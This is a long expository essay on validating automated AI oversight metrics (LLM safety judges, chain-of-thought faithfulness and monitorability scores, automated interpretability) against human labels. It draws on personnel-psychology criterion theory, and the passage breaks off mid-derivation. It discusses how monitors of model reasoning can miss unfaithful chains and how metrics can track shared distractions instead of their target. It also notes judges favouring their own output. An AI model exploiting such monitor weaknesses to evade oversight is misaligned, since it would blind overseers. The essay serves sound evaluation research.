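# Validating oversight and interpretability metrics when human judgment is a weak standard

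## How automated metrics are checked against people

An automated metric is a score that a computer program, often an AI model, gives to the output or inner workings of an AI system. Developers and safety researchers use such metrics because there is far more material than people can read. A metric is useful only if it measures the property its users care about, called its target. To check this, researchers usually ask a few people to label a small sample by hand. If the metric mostly gives the same labels, they let it grade everything else. The hand labels are the human standard, which many papers call the gold standard or ground truth. The panel is the people who supplied the labels, together with the instructions they followed.

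Checking an automated metric against human judgment is sound when people are good at the task, but for some questions in AI safety they are not. People disagree about what counts as harmful, and nobody can tell just by reading a paragraph of a model's reasoning whether it caused the answer that follows.

### The metrics

One widely used kind of metric is a judge, a language model prompted to grade text. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used two judges, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-3, to grade harmfulness. Each judge received a user's prompt, a model's text and a rubric of twenty safety principles, such as physical harm, privacy and election interference. It scored the text on every principle from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk). Li and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores and counted a text as unsafe when the average for any principle reached 4. They tested fifteen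 models on about 41,000 prompts each and graded both the final answers and the reasoning before them, roughly 1.2 million texts in total.

That reasoning is the model's chain of thought: the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers. Overseers would like to read it to find out what a model is up to, and this is only safe if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. A common faithfulness metric deletes one step at a time and records how much the model's confidence in its answer moves. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, give the formula for a chain $C$ with steps $c_1, \dots, c_T$ and final answer $a$:

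$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \setminus c_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after a four-step chain. The probability falls to 0.5 without the first step and to 0.8 without the third, and it stays the same without either of the others. The score is the average drop, (0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. A high score means the answer depends on the written steps, which the metric's designers take as a sign of faithfulness.

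Monitorability is a more modest property. It is whether a monitor reading the chain of thought could detect misbehaviour. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a judge score each chain from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning that the person would need to reach the same output). A chain in a different language from the user's prompt gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage. Emmons and colleagues tested their judge mainly on chains they deliberately garbled or cut, so their work is an exception to the usual reliance on human labels.

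The remaining kind of metric concerns a model's internals. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. For each token of text (a word or part of a word), a neuron outputs a number called its activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these internals, justifies the research on the grounds that behavioural safety measures are weak against failures such as deception. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, patterns of activity across many neurons that ideally each stand for one concept. They often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token.

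An automated interpretability score measures how well a written explanation of a neuron or feature predicts when that neuron or feature is active. OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read text on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and just over a thousand explanations scored 0.8 or higher. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced this simulation with tests that need less compute. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides whether a whole passage would activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a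 passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the explanation.

### The usual validation study

In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations that models write. Those in industry said that automated judges are almost always the default. A professor described collecting human labels for a small subset and comparing them with the automated scores. Another participant said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it."

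Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) followed the full routine in *IndicSafe*, a safety benchmark covering twelve South Asian languages. GPT-4o, the automated judge, sorted 60,000 model outputs into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled a 5% sample, balanced by harm category, language and model, under guidelines that mirrored the judge's prompt. A senior reviewer then pooled the annotators' opinions into a single label for each output. Other teams pool by majority vote or by averaging. The researchers computed the agreement between the judge and the human labels, found it good enough, and based their conclusions on the judge's labels for all 60,000 outputs.

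### What the agreement statistics measure

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate. Take 100 invented texts of which people call five unsafe:

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge: safe | 4 | 92 | 96 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The automated judge agreed with people on 93 of the 100 texts, but it missed four of the five unsafe ones. A program that marked every text safe would have agreed with people on 95.

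Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "unsafe":

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Both would say "unsafe" by chance on 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 of the texts and "safe" on 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912, so $p_e$ is 0.914. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The program that always answers "safe" gets a kappa of 0.

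Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

For graded scores, researchers often report a correlation, either Pearson's r on the scores or Spearman's on their ranks. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so a judge that scored every text exactly one point higher than the human did would have a correlation of 1 without ever matching the human score.

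Sensitivity and specificity treat the human labels as the truth instead of treating both raters alike. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe items that the judge flags (one in five in the table, or 20%), and specificity is the share of safe items that it clears (92 of 95, or 97%). Their average is the balanced accuracy. Sensitivity and specificity are usually the more useful figures for an overseer, because a missed danger and a false alarm have different consequences.

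### The Chain of Risk study

Li and colleagues validated their judges on 80 reasoning traces and final answers, chosen to balance the types of failure they were studying. Three people scored each text on the same twenty principles, which gave 1,600 scores per rater. Li and colleagues compared raters in pairs instead of pooling their scores, so their averages cover three pairs of people and six pairs of one judge and one person. Their kappa values measure agreement on whether a score reaches 4.

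| Texts | Statistic | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Pearson's r | 0.742 | 0.799 |
| Reasoning | Cohen's kappa | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Reasoning | Exact agreement | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Final answer | Pearson's r | 0.780 | 0.820 |
| Final answer | Cohen's kappa | 0.683 | 0.741 |
| Final answer | Exact agreement | 84.3% | 86.7% |

On every line, the judges were closer to the people than the people were to one another. Li and colleagues conclude that their pipeline is a "reliable proxy for human safety judgments". This is a good result by the field's usual standards. For comparison, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a kappa of 0.64 between the judge and people, and 0.67 among the annotators.

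These figures may not hold beyond the sample. The 1,600 scores come from only 80 texts, so a rare principle such as election interference may have had hardly any unsafe examples. The sample is also balanced, while unsafe texts are scarce in the data the judges were used on, and kappa depends heavily on how scarce they are. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% has a kappa of 0.75 on a sample that is half unsafe. Where one text in a hundred is unsafe, the same judge has a kappa of 0.22, and about six in seven of its flags are false alarms.

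### Reliability and validity

For a panel of raters, all of these statistics measure reliability, which is how consistent the labels are from one rater to the next. High reliability does not establish validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a score, because raters can be highly consistent about the wrong thing.

Experts can agree on whether a chain of thought is faithful and still be wrong. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled more than a thousand chains of thought. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements, then checked each other's labels, and the team discarded the cases they could not settle. The final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject area. Some of this agreement comes from the procedure, since discussion and discarding remove disagreement by design. More importantly,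 Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable, and the experts relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanation. Two people with the same list of signs can agree almost perfectly on whether a sign is present, but their agreement does not show whether the sign marks an unfaithful chain.

Noise is one of three ways a human standard can be weak. In *Chain of Risk*, for example, the three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.623 with one another on reasoning traces. Noise is a failure of reliability, and researchers can reduce it with more raters or correct for it statistically.

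Human judgment can miss part of what a metric is meant to measure. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted passages on which the features were active. The ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But some features matter for their effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation, with no simple pattern in the text before them. People who see only input passages cannot assess an explanation of that effect.

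Human labels can also be biased, when something irrelevant sways them. Angdembay and colleagues re-examined the FaithCoT-Bench labels and found that 69% of the chains marked unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Based on their counts, experts marked about 45% of wrong-answer chains as unfaithful, compared with 14% of right-answer chains. Models may well reason less faithfully when they go wrong, but the experts may also have taken a mistake as a sign of unfaithfulness. We can't tell from the labels alone how much each explanation contributes. Personnel psychologists call this kind of bias "contamination" and call narrowness "deficiency". Labels can have either problem even when kappa is high.

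The step-removal metric did worse than chance against these labels. Given a random pair of one faithful and one unfaithful chain, it ranked them correctly only 35% of the time. This result alone doesn't show whether the metric or the labels were at fault. Angdembay and colleagues offer a reason to blame the metric: a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, so its faithful chain scores low. They also found the same reversal on chains labeled without human judgment, through an experiment with planted hints.

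### What safety benchmarks rest on

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, external regulation or societal standard. The "truth value" a benchmark approximates is typically the output of an automated labeller or a judge. Some 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% test single exchanges, although people often use these systems in long conversations. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

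Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but their developers mostly respond by checking the reliability of the evaluator or the annotators, through voting schemes and agreement statistics. These checks don't establish whether, in the review's example, halving a toxicity score halves anyone's exposure to harm. Yu and colleagues ran into the same limits when they built their own benchmark of how models respond to teenagers in mental distress. They used a language model as the evaluator and checked it against expert judgments on 30 items, finding 77% exact agreement. Most of the disagreements arose where the expert had read a meaning beneath the literal wording, which may be what matters in that setting.

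Even a metric that correlates well with human ratings may get its scores from something other than what it is meant to measure. In the work of Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing came closest to the human ratings. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) took stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 and applied a rule that ignores the explanation and counts the marked tokens. Given the number of marks in the non-matching passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for language models that had read the explanation. Chen does not show that published rankings of features are wrong, and the language models did not appear to be counting marks. Still, a high score on those tests is poor evidence of a good explanation. Whether agreement with a human panel proves that a metric measures its target depends on what the people were measuring and what else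 could have produced the match.

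## What personnel psychology learned about criteria

Personnel psychologists, who study how organisations choose and manage workers, faced this problem long before anyone graded AI outputs. An employer who tests job applicants wants to know whether high scorers go on to do good work. To find out, a psychologist correlates the test scores with a later measure of the work, such as a supervisor's rating. Psychologists call the test the predictor and the measure of the work the criterion. A high correlation is evidence that the test works only if the criterion is sound, and over several decades psychologists came to doubt their criteria.

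### How the doubts arose

Some psychologists distrusted supervisors' ratings early on. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, called them "the least dependable of criteria" and preferred counts of output when output depended mainly on the worker's own ability and persistence. Ratings still became the usual criterion outside the military because they are cheap and easy to collect, and because employers find it plausible that a supervisor knows who is good at the job.

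US pilot selection in the Second World War showed what can go wrong with a convenient criterion, as the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, recounts in its history *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991). About 61% of US air cadets had failed flight training between 1926 and 1935, and in 1940 the War Department suddenly needed thousands of pilots. Psychologists built tests to choose among the applicants and used completion of training as the criterion. The tests predicted completion very well. In one trial, the Army Air Forces sent 1,311 men into pilot training regardless of their scores. Nobody in the lowest of nine score bands completed it, while about 76% of those in the highest band did.

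Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins checked whether such tests also identified good combat pilots. They asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would want flying beside them and two they would not. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree. The Army Air Forces compared its own tests with several measures of combat performance, including photographs of bombing strikes, and reached the same conclusion.

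The tests may still have been useful for predicting performance in combat, despite these findings. Men with low scores had mostly failed training and never reached the front, and a correlation shrinks when only high scorers are compared. Nominations are also opinions, and some pilots may have named their friends. But psychologists could no longer assume that a test that predicted success in training would also predict success in combat. Jenkins argued in a 1946 article, *Validity for What?*, that psychologists have to develop criteria, and that developing a good one may be as hard as developing a good test. Yet between 1920 and 1940 psychologists had published hundreds of articles on tests and almost none on criteria.

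After the war, psychologists tried hard to correct the usual errors in supervisors' ratings. Raters tend to be lenient and to give a worker similar marks on supposedly separate qualities (the halo effect). In 1963 two psychologists introduced a rating scale that described an example of behaviour at each point, so that every rater would mean the same thing by a 4. In 1972 others shuffled the examples and hid which quality each one measured. By the 1980s researchers were training raters to observe systematically and keep diaries. According to the National Research Council, the new formats had no consistent effect on halo, leniency or reliability, and the training brought no dramatic gain in precision. This is some reason to doubt that a more detailed rubric will, by itself, correct the errors in human labels of AI outputs.

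### Thorndike's ultimate criterion

Robert Thorndike, a psychologist who served in the Army Air Forces programme, gave personnel psychologists terms for the difference between what they measured and what they wanted to achieve. In *Personnel Selection*, Thorndike (1949) used the term "ultimate criterion" for everything that choosing or training people for a job is finally meant to achieve. The book grew out of a wartime report, *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947), which gives the example of a bombardier. The ultimate criterion for a bombardier might be to drop every bomb precisely on its target in combat, but this is incomplete because a bombardier also had to fire a gun. Thorndike thought a full statement of the goal would nearly always have several parts, and that researchers could rarely if ever measure it.

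Researchers therefore work with stand-ins. Thorndike called the earliest available stand-in the immediate criterion. For a pilot, this was passing or failing primary flight training. Intermediate criteria come later and include results in advanced training, gunnery scores and ratings by superior officers. Thorndike classed even an officer's rating of a man in combat as intermediate, because the Air Forces ultimately cared about how well the man actually flew and fought.

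People have to define the ultimate criterion by deciding what they want from the job, because no experiment can reveal it. Thorndike warned that this could take "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching". Researchers could test a stand-in by correlating it with the ultimate criterion, but they almost never have the data, so they have to judge by reasoning whether the stand-in calls for the same knowledge, skills and aptitudes as the real task. Thorndike called this quality relevance and ranked it above reliability.

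The ranking reflects the different kinds of damage that random error and irrelevance do. Random error in a criterion can only weaken its correlations, and a larger sample makes up for much of the loss. An irrelevant but consistent element can create a correlation that has nothing to do with the goal. Thorndike's example is a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school. The school involves reading and written exams, so people with large vocabularies may well get better grades. The test would appear to work but be useless for choosing combat gunners.

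Objective measures can fail too. Elsewhere in the Army Air Forces report, Thorndike reports how consistently trainee bombardiers performed from one mission to the next, measured by how far their bombs fell from the target. The median reliability was 0.08, which is close to chance. Other findings indicated that the error depended as much on the pilot as on the bombardier. Thorndike was harsher about summary ratings, which at worst were an "unguided, intuitive impression", and reported very little success in predicting them.

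Sometimes researchers could not tell which of two measures should be the standard for the other. One Air Forces school developed a gunnery sighting test that some observers thought was as close to combat firing as almost anything in the training course. Thorndike concluded that it would be futile to "validate" such a test against training grades, because if the two disagreed, the grades might well be at fault.

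### Deficiency, contamination and two other biases

A year after Thorndike's book, Brogden and Taylor (1950) observed in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* that psychologists were known for insisting on validation but had put little effort into working out how to construct a criterion. They classified the ways a criterion can be biased. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists four biases adapted from their paper: deficiency, contamination, scale unit bias and distortion.

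Take a sales representative whose employer uses sales volume as the criterion. Suppose that the representative's real worth to the company, $U$, depends equally on selling skill $S$ and on service to customers after the sale, $C$. Sales volume, $V$, depends on selling skill and on the luck of the territory, $L$:

$$U = S + C \qquad\qquad V = S + L$$

Sales volume is deficient because it omits service and contaminated because it includes the luck of the territory. It is relevant only because selling skill appears in both equations. If $S$, $C$ and $L$ are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between sales volume and real worth is 0.5. Texas Wesleyan University's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* measures relevance as the share of variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for, which here is 0.5², or 25%.

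Scale unit bias arises when equal steps on a scale do not represent equal steps in performance. Raising annual sales from $900,000 to $1 million may take far more skill than raising them from $100,000 to $200,000, but both count as the same gain in sales volume. Distortion comes from combining measures with the wrong weights. If the company added a customer survey but gave it a tenth of the weight of sales, service would still count for too little in the combined score.

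The predictor itself can also contaminate a criterion. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions more highly. The test will seem to predict good decisions even if it predicts nothing. Supervisors' liking for their subordinates also influences their ratings.

Some textbooks, including the Texas Wesleyan University chapter, count random error as a form of contamination. Thorndike's reasoning suggests keeping the two apart. If a company averages each representative's sales over many years, random fluctuations will largely cancel out, but the advantage of a rich territory will remain.

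### How to validate a criterion

Psychologists can check a hiring test against a criterion, but they usually have nothing to check the criterion against. Gottfredson (1991) started from this problem in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* and argued that validating a criterion means testing two inferences.

The first inference is about what the measure captures, which Gottfredson calls its construct validity. A researcher might find that sales volume mostly reflects persistence in closing deals, along with the wealth of the territory. The second inference is that this kind of performance serves the organisation's goal, which Gottfredson calls relevance. Persistence in closing deals may help a company that wants to grow fast but harm one that depends on repeat business. The inferences have to come in this order because nobody can judge whether a kind of performance is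 useful without knowing what it is. If the company changes its goal, it has to reconsider relevance even if the measure stays the same.

This is more than an employer has to show for a hiring test. An employer can use a test without fully understanding why it predicts good work, because its correlation with the criterion already gives some idea of how useful it is. There is no such correlation for the criterion itself. Gottfredson hoped that measures of organisational effectiveness might one day provide one, but until then the case for a criterion's relevance depends on theory and judgment.

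Two criteria can be equally valid and have quite different defects. Suppose a second company judges its sales representatives by a customer survey, $W$, which reflects service and the mood of the customers, $M$:

$$W = C + M$$

If $M$ is also independent and varies as much as the rest, the survey and sales volume each have a correlation of 0.5 with real worth, but their correlation with each other is zero. Suppose both companies have two hiring tests, a perfect test of selling skill and a perfect test of service. Each test has a correlation of 0.71 with real worth, so they are equally good.

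| | Sales volume | Customer survey | Real worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of selling skill | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Test of service | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The company that validates against sales volume would keep the first test and discard the second, and the company with the survey would do the opposite. Each would discard a test as good as the one it kept. Gottfredson warns of this risk for organisations that try to save money by validating one benchmark and comparing every other measure with it. Two measures with the same moderate correlation to a benchmark may have very different defects. If nobody has validated the benchmark, the measure most similar to it may not be the best.

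Whether a defect matters depends partly on what the hiring test measures, a point Gottfredson takes from Brogden and Taylor. If the territory a salesperson happens to get is unrelated to any of the tests under consideration, it lowers all their correlations with sales by the same proportion, and the best test still ranks first. Contamination that is related to a test is a more serious problem. If managers give the richest territories to applicants with high scores on one test, that test will predict sales even if it measures nothing of value. Gottfredson adds that in practice it is hard to know which of these situations applies.

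Even a carefully built criterion needs these checks. Gottfredson quotes the psychologist Robert Wherry, who remarked in 1957 that the field did not know what it was doing but was "doing it very carefully". A common way to build a criterion is to list all the tasks in a job, have experts rate their importance, and test workers on a sample. Gottfredson points out that such samples often leave out rare tasks, which biases them towards routine work. Workers are also tested on each task in isolation, whereas on the job they have to juggle several and decide which comes first. The experts' ratings cannot correct for tasks that were never on the researcher's list.

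### The Job Performance Measurement Project

In the 1980s the US armed forces made an unusually thorough attempt to build better criteria. They select and assign recruits with the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of ten written tests, which they had traditionally validated against grades in military training. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) explains why those grades were unsatisfactory. They came largely from written tests, so they may have depended more on verbal ability than the jobs did, and they could leave out skills such as handling equipment. Gottfredson reports a frequent worry that the military was rejecting people who were not academic but would have been good at their jobs.

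The Job Performance Measurement Project developed at least 16 types of measure and tried them on first-term enlisted personnel. Seven types measured performance on specific tasks through methods such as work samples, computer simulations and supervisors' ratings of single tasks. The other nine were broader ratings, in which supervisors, peers and the workers themselves each rated performance on groups of tasks, on dimensions of behaviour and overall.

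None of these measured performance in combat, which is close to what Thorndike would have called the ultimate criterion. Gottfredson uses combat as an example of a goal for which researchers must usually find a substitute. In combat, soldiers have to improvise when equipment is damaged, spare parts are missing and communications are broken, and they face personal danger that no examiner can reproduce. The project settled for performance on the job and used a hands-on test as the benchmark for it. A soldier carries out a sample of real tasks, such as navigating across country, giving first aid or firing a rifle, and an examiner scores the result.

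Hands-on tests are expensive, so the services wanted to know whether something cheaper could replace them. The National Research Council reports these correlations with hands-on scores:

| Cheaper measure | Jobs compared | Correlation with hands-on test |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about how to do the task | 3 in the Air Force | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Written test of job knowledge | 16 in the Army, Marine Corps and Navy | 0.35 to 0.61 |
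| Written test of training course content | 9 in the Army | 0.14 to 0.58 |
| Job-specific ratings | 9 in the Army | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Supervisors' ratings | 6 in the Navy and Air Force | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| Peers' ratings | 6 in the Navy and Air Force | 0.09 to 0.45 |

Random error is part of the reason the correlations fall short of 1. For one Navy job, correcting for it would raise the correlation between job knowledge and hands-on performance from 0.43 to about 0.55. That is still far from 1, so the two tests measure partly different things.

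Ratings, the most widely used criterion in civilian work, did worst, and the council concluded that they were not the best available substitute for a hands-on test. This does not show that they were bad measures of performance, because a hands-on test measures what people can do when an examiner is watching, and a supervisor may know more about what they do on an ordinary day. Results from the Army suggested that ratings captured effort, leadership and discipline, which the services value and hands-on tests miss. A 1995 meta-analysis by Bommer and colleagues, which the Texas Wesleyan University chapter cites, found a similar gap in civilian data, with a corrected correlation of only 0.389 between objective and subjective measures of performance.

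The aptitude battery and written tests of job knowledge both reward vocabulary, grammar and skill at multiple-choice questions. The council warned that because "the predictor and the criterion are similarly contaminated", a correlation between them may be spurious. This problem is especially important for AI metrics. In all nine Army jobs, scores on the written test of course content correlated more strongly with the written test of job knowledge than with hands-on performance. For tank crew, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.23. The two written tests also covered overlapping material, so their shared format may not fully explain the difference.

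Even the benchmark, the hands-on score for Marine riflemen, rested on judgment, because it combined many tasks using weights that experts set. A general aptitude score from the battery had a correlation of 0.51 with land navigation scores but only 0.13 with live rifle fire scores. With the same riflemen and the same test answers, the aptitude battery would have looked like a better predictor of a rifleman's performance if the experts had given navigation more weight, and a worse one if they had given shooting more.

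### Construct validity

Qualities such as anxiety and intelligence are even harder to measure than job performance, because no one can observe them directly. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes construct validity as the committee's chief innovation. A construct is a quality that a theory proposes in order to explain what people do.

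Researchers use construct validation when no single criterion is good enough to define the quality a test is meant to measure. They work out what should happen if the test measures that quality, and then check. On a test of anxiety, people with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. Scores should rise before surgery, and they should correlate only weakly with vocabulary. If a prediction fails, the test may be bad or the theory may be wrong, and it can take more studies to find out which. No single correlation is decisive, and a supervisor's or a psychiatrist's opinion becomes one piece of evidence among others.

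This is the tradition behind Gottfredson's first inference. Gottfredson treats validation as hypothesis testing, in which a measure gains support when plausible rival explanations of its scores fail. In a 1989 chapter titled *Validity*, the psychologist Samuel Messick named the two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the measure is too broad and responds to things outside the construct. These threats closely resemble deficiency and contamination, and the National Research Council uses Messick's terms to explain the older ones. But Messick's terms apply to any measure, so a researcher should look for both faults in the predictor as well as the criterion.

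### From hiring tests to AI metrics

The parts of a validation study for an automated metric match those of a study of a hiring test:

| Personnel selection | AI evaluation | Example from *Chain of Risk* |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring test (predictor) | Automated metric | Scores from two language-model judges |
| Supervisor's rating (criterion) | Human labels | Scores from three annotators |
| Full value of the work (ultimate criterion) | Target | How much harm the text could lead to |

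All four biases on SIOP's list can occur in the human labels. In *Chain of Risk*, the labels are deficient if they miss harms outside the twenty safety principles. They are contaminated if an annotator gives a harmless passage a high score because it contains alarming words. Averaging the scores assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Using the same cut-off for every principle gives a privacy breach the same weight as physical danger, which an overseer may not want.

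Gottfredson's two inferences also apply here. Researchers need to find out what the annotators were responding to, and then whether a measure of that serves the overseer's purpose. Statistics on agreement between a judge and a panel don't establish either.

FaithCoT-Bench provides a good AI counterpart to Thorndike's vocabulary test. Its expert labellers marked a chain of thought as unfaithful far more often when the answer was wrong. A program could therefore predict their labels without reading the reasoning, by marking a chain as unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong. From the published counts, its sensitivity and specificity against the expert labels would both be about 69%. Given a random pair of one faithful and one unfaithful chain, it would rank them correctly about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. That is far better than the step-removal metric, which at least examines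 whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Yet the program's output would not help an overseer determine whether a model that gives the right answer reached it through the stated reasoning.

The analogy with hiring breaks down in an important way because a language-model judge and a human annotator read the same text. If it is long, fluent or full of alarming words, both may react to that, and their shared reaction raises the correlation between their ratings. In hiring, an applicant takes a test on a single day, and a supervisor later watches months of work. Charm may affect the supervisor's rating and skill at multiple choice may affect the test score, but these influences have little to do with each other. Such unrelated influences lower the correlation between score and rating, so they usually make a good test look worse than it is.

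A small model shows how much this can matter. Let $Q$ be the target and $D$ a distraction in the text, such as an alarming tone. Treat them as independent and put every score on a scale with a variance of 1. Human labels $H$ and a metric $A$ each respond to both, with some random error:

$$H = hQ + kD + \text{error} \qquad\qquad A = aQ + bD + \text{error}$$

If the errors are independent, the correlation between the metric and the labels is $ha + kb$. The first term comes from the target, and the second comes entirely from the shared distraction. Suppose that people respond equally to both, with $h$ and $k$ at 0.6, and compare two metrics:

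| | Weight on target | Weight on distraction | Correlation with human labels | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| Metric 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

A researcher who chose the metric that agreed more with people would pick Metric 1, even though Metric 2 measures the target much better. In hiring, this reversal is less likely because the weight $b$ on whatever distracts the supervisor would usually be near zero. The exceptions are cases like the written tests in the military project, where predictor and criterion had the same format, as is normal for AI judges.

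A model judge does not get tired and has no friends among the developers of the models it rates, though some judges tend to prefer their own output. When something distracts human raters but does not affect the judge, their agreement understates the judge's quality, just as in hiring. However, the correlation alone does not show which distractions the judge and the raters share.

Judges and annotators can also miss the same things. *IndicSafe* gives annotators guidelines that mirror the judge's prompt, which is sensible for testing whether the judge follows instructions as people do. But if the instructions leave out some kind of harm, the judge and the annotators may both overlook it and agree that the text is safe. Annotators who see the judge's verdict before labeling can also be influenced by it, just as a supervisor's rating of an employee can be influenced by knowing the employee's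 test score.

An automated judge also differs from a hiring test in that it replaces people who could have read the same text, rather than forecasting work that has not happened yet. It is more like the written test that might replace a hands-on one. The National Research Council suggested a stricter condition than correlation for such a substitute. Decisions about which selection tests to use, and about whom to select and for what job, should be the same with either measure. For a judge, the equivalent would be that people and the judge choose the same model as the safer one. A high correlation across thousands of texts does not guarantee this, because one model may write in a style that the judge rates more highly than people do.

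The military researchers could look for shared contamination because they had a criterion in another format. Writing well does little to help a soldier strip a rifle, so the researchers could use hands-on scores to check the written tests. The nearest equivalent for an AI metric is evidence that does not come from reading the same text, such as the result when someone tries to follow a model's dangerous instructions. This evidence will have its own deficiencies, as the hands-on tests did, but it is less likely to be affected by irrelevant features of the text that sway both the judge and the panel.

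## The view that agreement with people is the right test once noise is removed

Many developers accept that human labels are noisy but still regard human judgment as the right standard. They think raters measure the right thing with some random error, which researchers can reduce by collecting more labels or correct for statistically.

### Why people might be the right standard

For some targets, people's judgment determines the right answer. If nearly all of a paragraph's intended readers find it unclear, it is unclear, and no further evidence could show that they were mistaken. People's reactions also determine some kinds of harm, such as whether a joke is degrading, but not others, such as whether instructions for making a toxin work. For a target such as clarity, readers' considered opinion is close to Thorndike's ultimate criterion, so a metric that predicts that opinion measures what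 its users care about.

People also use most of what AI systems produce. A travel plan should suit the traveller, so a metric that gives high scores to plans travellers dislike is useless. Individual raters make mistakes when they are tired or misread the instructions, but unrelated mistakes largely cancel out when enough people rate the same text.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built on this premise. The paper describes user feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, as the gold standard for open-ended tasks. For each new task, a language model writes 17 candidate judges, and the system adds suitable metrics from a bank of 48 existing ones. A regression on fewer than 100 human labels then gives the most weight to the candidates that best track those labels. On one set of product descriptions, the combined metric had a Kendall correlation of 0.38 with people's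 verdicts, compared with 0.27 for a single judge running on the same model. Kendall correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of each pair of items. Ryan and colleagues also check that a metric's score falls when a text is deliberately made worse and stays steady when it is only rephrased, but agreement with people determines what goes into the metric.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) selected language-model judges by their agreement with people. They had 54 models and three expert annotators score 1,994 answers against reference answers. A model passed the first stage if its scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 did. The second stage compared each model's agreement with individual annotators, measured by kappa, to the annotators' agreement with one another, which averaged 0.801. Han and colleagues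 classed 23 models as "human-like" because their agreement with people was within the normal human range. They called four others "super-consistent" because their agreement was unusually high, and left open whether these models are more reliable than people or are oversimplifying.

### Correcting for random error

The idea of removing noise has an exact form. Let $T$ be the average score that a text would get from an unlimited number of similar raters with the same instructions. One rater's label is then $H = T + e$, where $e$ is that rater's error. Suppose that the errors average zero and are unrelated to $T$, to one another and to the metric $A$. Two raters then have only $T$ in common, so the correlation between their labels is the share of the variance that comes from $T$:

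$$r_{HH} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_H^2}$$

This is the reliability of one rater. The error adds nothing to the covariance between the metric and the labels, but it does spread the labels out, which lowers the correlation:

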